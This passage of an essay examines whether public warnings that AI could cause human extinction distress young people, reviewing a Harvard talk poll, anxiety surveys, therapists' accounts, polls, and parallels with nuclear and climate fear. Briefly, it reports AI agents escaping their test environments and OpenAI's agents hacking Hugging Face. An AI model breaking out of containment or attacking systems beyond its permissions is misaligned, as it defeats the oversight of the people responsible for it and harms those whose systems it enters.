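LeCun, who now runs his own company, AMI Labs, told Forlini that he had no concerns about extinction. He blamed the summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke out of their test environments, on "horribly designed" containment. He called it "incredibly destructive" for Anthropic's and OpenAI's chief executives to tell an already terrified public that AI could kill everyone, and said it was the worst marketing campaign imaginable. Ng had described similar talk as a way to attract investors. Both could be right if such talk appeals to investors while frightening everyone else, but their disagreement shows how little a warning alone reveals about the speaker's motives. LeCun also blamed the distress of laboratory employees on the "paranoia" of effective altruists, but did not show that these employees were wrong about their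 own work.

Ball objected to the authority that journalists gave the speakers. He found it odd that a junior researcher's resignation had set off a panic over years-old claims, and was dismayed that so few reporters asked where those claims came from. When Hinton said on the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only respond with astonishment. Ball is right that she should have pressed him. But he thinks the real counter-argument concerns how the industry frames the debate rather than the probabilities, which won't help a frightened reader who wants to know whether the estimate is right.

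The security specialists who spoke to Hall for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* were more helpful to such a reader. Artem Dinaburg of the firm Trail of Bits said that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents, and that better security practice might be the more attainable place to start. He wouldn't predict the future, and he conceded that alignment looked much harder than his own work. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne was less reassuring, warning that thousands of AI agents working together would eventually find a way in.

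### One chance in ten and near-certainty

The LessWrong objection applies much less to Hubinger's statement than to Yudkowsky's. Hubinger gives a number, presents it as his own estimate, and leaves open the possibility that things will go well. A reader can compare "more than 10%" with LeCun's lack of any concern and see that experts disagree, while someone who reads only that everyone will die has no reason to look for a second opinion.

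The hedged estimate may be no easier to live with. Spread evenly over a decade, 10% is about 1% a year, many times a healthy teenager's ordinary risk of dying. It also came from Hubinger, who was in charge of alignment science at a company preparing to sell shares to the public. He was harder to dismiss than Yudkowsky, whom readers could write off as an eccentric outsider. Hubinger also told readers that his employer had no plan yet, though he kept working there, whereas Yudkowsky gave his readers something to demand.

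The September warnings reached people with power. Fortune reports that Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, though he had already been calling for regulation.

Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, counts even moderate probabilities of mass extinction among the most extreme views of AI risk, and thinks they reached the public partly because fear sells. But he also argues that earlier warnings had mostly died out within their own communities, and that Coxon's post spread because events had already made people uneasy. In July, OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI had announced a breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem in mathematics. Someone who slept badly that September may have been frightened by the post, the hacking,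 or both.

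## What is known about doom messages and young people's distress

No published study seems to have shown young people a doom message and then measured their distress. The existing evidence consists of one before-and-after test of belief, a weak survey of existential anxiety about AI, accounts from therapists and parents, and many polls. Each covers only some of the steps between hearing a doom message and living worse because of it, and nobody appears to have followed the same people through all of them.

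The missing study wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could randomly assign people aged 18 to 24 to read a flat claim that AI will cause human extinction, a hedged estimate of that risk, or an unrelated article, then ask about their mood and sleep that day and a month later. The study would need the group with the unrelated article because many young people are anxious whatever they read.

### A talk at Harvard

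The closest thing to an experiment took place in March 2026, when Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then spent about 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments. They polled the audience before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 89 people answered both times, and that the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent, rose from about 50% to about 70%. Kestin and Soares told respondents to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded.

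The change was smaller than it looks from those medians. People chose from seven bands, and the median moved from one band to the next. The average rose by only about six percentage points, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times.

Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, and as a group they became noticeably more confident in their answers. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Critics of flat claims worry about listeners like the newcomers, who knew little beforehand and left more alarmed and more certain.

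So a doom message can change what people believe, at least for an evening. But there was no comparison group, the audience had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, and some people may have felt they should give a higher number afterwards. One of the study's two authors gave the talk. Only four of the 89 were undergraduates, and nobody asked the audience how they felt.

The views of people who know the field seem harder to change. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that AI experts became slightly more concerned after short readings on AI safety, but the increase was too small to show that the readings had any effect.

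Most teenagers are presumably closer to the newcomers than to the experts, though that doesn't mean they believe every warning. Kestin and Soares cite a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates in which about 40% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A year earlier, 70% of American voters in a national poll had agreed with the same statement. Harvard students aren't typical of young people, but the comparison doesn't support the idea that the young are especially easy to persuade.

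### Attempts to measure the fear itself

In *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 300 people in Saudi Arabia recruited through social media in the second half of 2023. They reported that 96% had a fear of death connected with AI, which would be alarming if accurate.

The survey almost certainly isn't a reliable measure of anxiety about AI. The researchers took a standard questionnaire about existential anxiety, with statements such as "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety", and put the words "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" in front of each one. They didn't give anyone the original version, so there is no way to tell how much of the anxiety had to do with AI. Nearly half the participants (143 of 300) said they were unaware of recent AI developments such as ChatGPT, so they are very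 unlikely to have been worried about superintelligence. The text and tables also disagree about basic facts, including how many participants were in their thirties.

Participants under 20 were the least anxious age group, averaging 7.6 out of 13, compared with 10.4 for those in their fifties. But the survey excluded people with a history of mental illness, whom frightening predictions may hurt most.

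Jo (2026), a psychiatric review published in August as *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, is a better guide to the clinical question. Jo lists existential and catastrophic anxiety about the future as one of five kinds of AI anxiety, and notes that warnings from prominent experts may strengthen it, which is the mechanism the critics describe. But Jo also writes that AI anxiety is not an established diagnosis, that evidence of it causing psychiatric symptoms is limited, and that it is best understood as a source of stress that can worsen existing vulnerabilities. Among young adults, Jo thinks job insecurity and uncertain career prospects are the more likely causes.

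The review also helps to explain why so little is known. The Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, which Jo presents as the representative tool for measuring AI anxiety, covers four areas: learning to use AI, losing work to it, society's dependence on it, and humanlike machines. It doesn't cover extinction, so even a large study of students using the scale wouldn't show how many of them expect AI to kill them.

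Jo asks clinicians to judge whether a patient's fear is out of proportion to the real threat. That is reasonable advice for most fears, but it is hard to follow for fear of extinction from AI because experts disagree widely about the risk. A clinician can still find out whether the patient is sleeping, studying and seeing friends, and can treat problems in those areas without taking a position on superintelligence.

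### Therapists, parents and silent readers

After the warnings of September 2026, journalists began to collect accounts of frightened people. Coleman (2026), in *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, cites a New York Times interview in which Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, said that fears about AI now came up regularly in her work. She said she had never seen an existential threat like it in her career, and that even clients outside the technology industry talked about it. Another therapist, Mark Wilkes, called the feeling "techistential dread". His definition includes wondering whether a new advance will increase or reduce opportunities, so it is much broader than a fear of dying.

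These therapists are well placed to notice a change in what clients talk about. But a practice in Silicon Valley will see far more AI workers than most, and neither therapist was speaking specifically about young people. A client who brings up AI may also have been anxious about other things for years.

The mother Shammas describes is Molly Kinder, a 46-year-old former think-tank researcher who runs an organisation concerned with AI and jobs. She had just hugged her four-year-old goodbye when she read the warnings and stopped abruptly. She knew the policy debate well, but said she "immediately reacted to it as a mother". Her story is good evidence that a warning can frighten a well-informed adult within seconds, but it doesn't establish whether her children were harmed. Children as young as four don't read social media, so many may first learn of the danger from their parents, or their parents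 may shield them from it.

KIRO 7's *Survey* (2026) reports a finding by the therapy company Thriveworks that one in four Americans feels anxious about AI. Thriveworks published the figure alongside therapists' advice on how to cope, and it benefits if people see this anxiety as common and treatable.

Counting distressed comments, like those on the forums, can give a badly misleading estimate of how many readers are distressed. Suppose, as an invented example, that a doom message attracts 500 comments, 30 of them from people in distress, and another 50,000 people read it without commenting. If distressed readers are as likely to comment as everyone else, about 3,000 readers, or 6%, are distressed. But distressed readers may be more likely to comment because they want comfort. If they are ten times as likely, only about 320 readers are distressed, well under 1%. Or they may be less likely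 to comment because they close the page and tell nobody. If they are a tenth as likely, nearly 20,000 readers are distressed, or 39%.

The same 30 comments are consistent with all three cases. People who quote such comments as proof of widespread harm are guessing, as are people who dismiss that harm because most of the other 470 commenters seemed fine.

### What the polls measure

Polls avoid this problem by questioning a representative sample, but their questions have mostly not been about distress over doom messages. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (June 2026) found that 55% of American adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 31% in 2021. Concern rose more among under-30s than in any other age group, but it started from the lowest level and only caught up with that of older adults.

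People can be concerned about AI without being distressed by it. The question was also about daily life, where people encounter chatbots and automated job applications. Pew's headline is about work, with 73% of under-30s expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024.

The timing doesn't clearly show that doom messages raised concern, either. Concern among under-30s rose from 29% in 2022 to 42% in 2023. Yudkowsky's TIME article came out that year, but millions of people also tried a chatbot for the first time. Concern fell to 39% in 2024 and then rose again, all before Coxon resigned.

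The American Psychological Association measures distress more directly, because it asks Americans what causes them stress. In its 2025 survey, according to MediaPost's *Poll*, 57% of adults, or roughly 150 million people, said that the rise of AI was a significant source of stress, up from 49% a year earlier. Newport's figure of tens of millions harmed may therefore be a fair guess at how many people AI troubles. But it isn't evidence that predictions of extinction are to blame, because people may be stressed about AI for other reasons, such as losing clients as a translator.

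The American Psychological Association's *Stress in America™ 2026* (2026) can't show what effect the September warnings had, because the pollsters finished questioning their 3,132 adults on 24 August. Keating (2026), in *APA survey finds U.S. adults report stress, social withdrawal and AI*, reports that the leading worries were the cost of living, named by 77%, and the future of the nation, named by 74%. Keating gives no figure for stress about AI at any age, but does describe AI as a source of comfort, reporting that 49% of the people who used it had talked to it as a friend. The survey also found that 72% of adults were less shocked by bad news than they used to be. That fits MIRI's belief that audiences have gone numb, and it suggests that many people who see a doom message will scroll past it.

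Many young people are already struggling with their mental health. In October 2025, 36% of American adults under 30 rated their mental health as only fair or poor, compared with 9% of those aged 65 and over, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Euronews (2026) reports that 85% of people aged 18 to 24 showed at least mild signs of anxiety, stress or depression in a survey of 19,000 adults in 18 countries, which the insurer AXA and the polling firm Ipsos carried out in January and February 2026. AXA's *5 things you need to know about mental health in 2026* (2026) reports severe levels in 43% of that age group.

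Given these figures, nobody can take a distressed 20-year-old who mentions AI as proof that a doom message caused the distress. But the figures also mean that a flat prediction of extinction reaches an audience in which a large minority is already unwell. If Jo is right that AI anxiety worsens existing vulnerabilities, those are the people to worry about.

AXA's survey also found a different way in which AI may be hurting people. Of those surveyed, 63% used AI for information and advice on mental health, and 28% said that it had led them to harmful behaviour. Bad advice from chatbots is a present harm that would continue even if everyone stopped talking about extinction, so critics are wrong to blame such cases on people who spread doom messages.

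### Growing up with the bomb

Earlier generations also grew up hearing that everyone might die. Poikolainen and colleagues (2004) followed Finnish adolescents for five years and found that those who often feared nuclear war were more likely to have a common mental disorder as young adults. This bears on the last step of the claim of harm, that fear of mass death in adolescence leads to worse mental health later.

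Fear of nuclear war resembles fear of AI in ways that should worry people who flatly predict extinction from AI. The catastrophe would be sudden and total, a few governments and institutions control the risk, and a teenager can do almost nothing about it. But the Finnish researchers studied fear itself rather than the effect of messages. Adolescents who are prone to anxiety may also be more likely both to dwell on war and to become ill later, which even a careful follow-up can't entirely rule out. It would also be odd to conclude that nobody should have told young people about nuclear weapons, since the bombs existed and public alarm about them helped push governments towards arms control.

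### Growing up with climate change

Researchers have much more data on climate change. In 2021, Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. According to *Hope and Fear*, a later study of Californian adolescents, 59% of those surveyed were very or extremely worried about climate change and 75% found the future frightening. Asked about the effects of these feelings, 45% said they harmed their daily lives, and 39% were hesitant to have children. More than half agreed that humanity is doomed, according to VICE's *fifty six percent of young people think humanity is doomed*.

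Most of the young people in a large international survey thought humanity was doomed long before the public had heard of Coxon or Hubinger. A prediction of extinction from AI gives some of them a second reason to think so, which probably makes the prediction easier to accept and harder to identify as the cause of how they feel.

In The Independent's *Three-quarters of young people think the ‘future is frightening’*, Caroline Hickman, one of the survey's authors, calls children's anxiety "a completely rational reaction" to inadequate action on climate change. The survey links distress to the belief that governments are failing, and its authors did not blame the people who spread the bad news. People who make doom messages about AI could likewise say that the danger and the failure to deal with it cause the distress, and that they merely report both. But the young people answered all the questions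 at one time, so hopelessness could instead have led them to judge their governments more harshly.

About 60% of the young people in the survey also said that others had ignored or dismissed their feelings, and the researchers wanted public discussion to encourage them to speak. This finding counts against simply dismissing the fear. An adult who tells a frightened student that AI doom is a cult may be right that extinction is unlikely and still leave the student feeling worse.

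Newer climate research covers younger people than the AI polls do. Orygen's *Three in four young people say climate change is affecting their wellbeing* (2026) draws on a survey of 16,230 Australians aged 14 to 19, of whom 76% reported some negative effect from climate change. The figure covers safety and daily life as well as feelings, so it may include teenagers who have lived through fires or floods. This weakens the comparison with AI, because teenagers can be distressed by smoke without ever hearing a prediction, while almost everything they know about extinction from AI comes from other people's statements. If fear of extinction from AI is widespread among them, those statements must account for more of it than predictions do for climate distress.

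Climate researchers have also tested gloomy messages in an experiment. Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tried 11 short interventions on nearly 60,000 people in 63 countries. The one designed to provoke negative emotions about climate change did the most to make people willing to share climate information on social media, but it reduced the effort they put into a tedious task that got real trees planted. The experiment didn't measure lasting distress, and a dull task is a poor proxy for a career in alignment or a campaign for a treaty. Still, it suggests that a frightening message may be shared more than a calm one while leaving the people who share it slightly less willing to do anything laborious. If AI messages work the same way, bluntness would help MIRI reach voters, but would also expose many more teenagers to a prediction they never looked for.

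Hannah Ritchie, a data scientist who writes about climate change, has asked people to stop telling children that they will die from it. She thinks the message is cruel and discouraging, but her argument also relies on the message being false. Climate scientists do not predict that warming will kill all of today's children, so she can ask campaigners to be both kinder and more accurate. Critics cannot make quite the same request of Yudkowsky, because he believes that AI will kill today's children.
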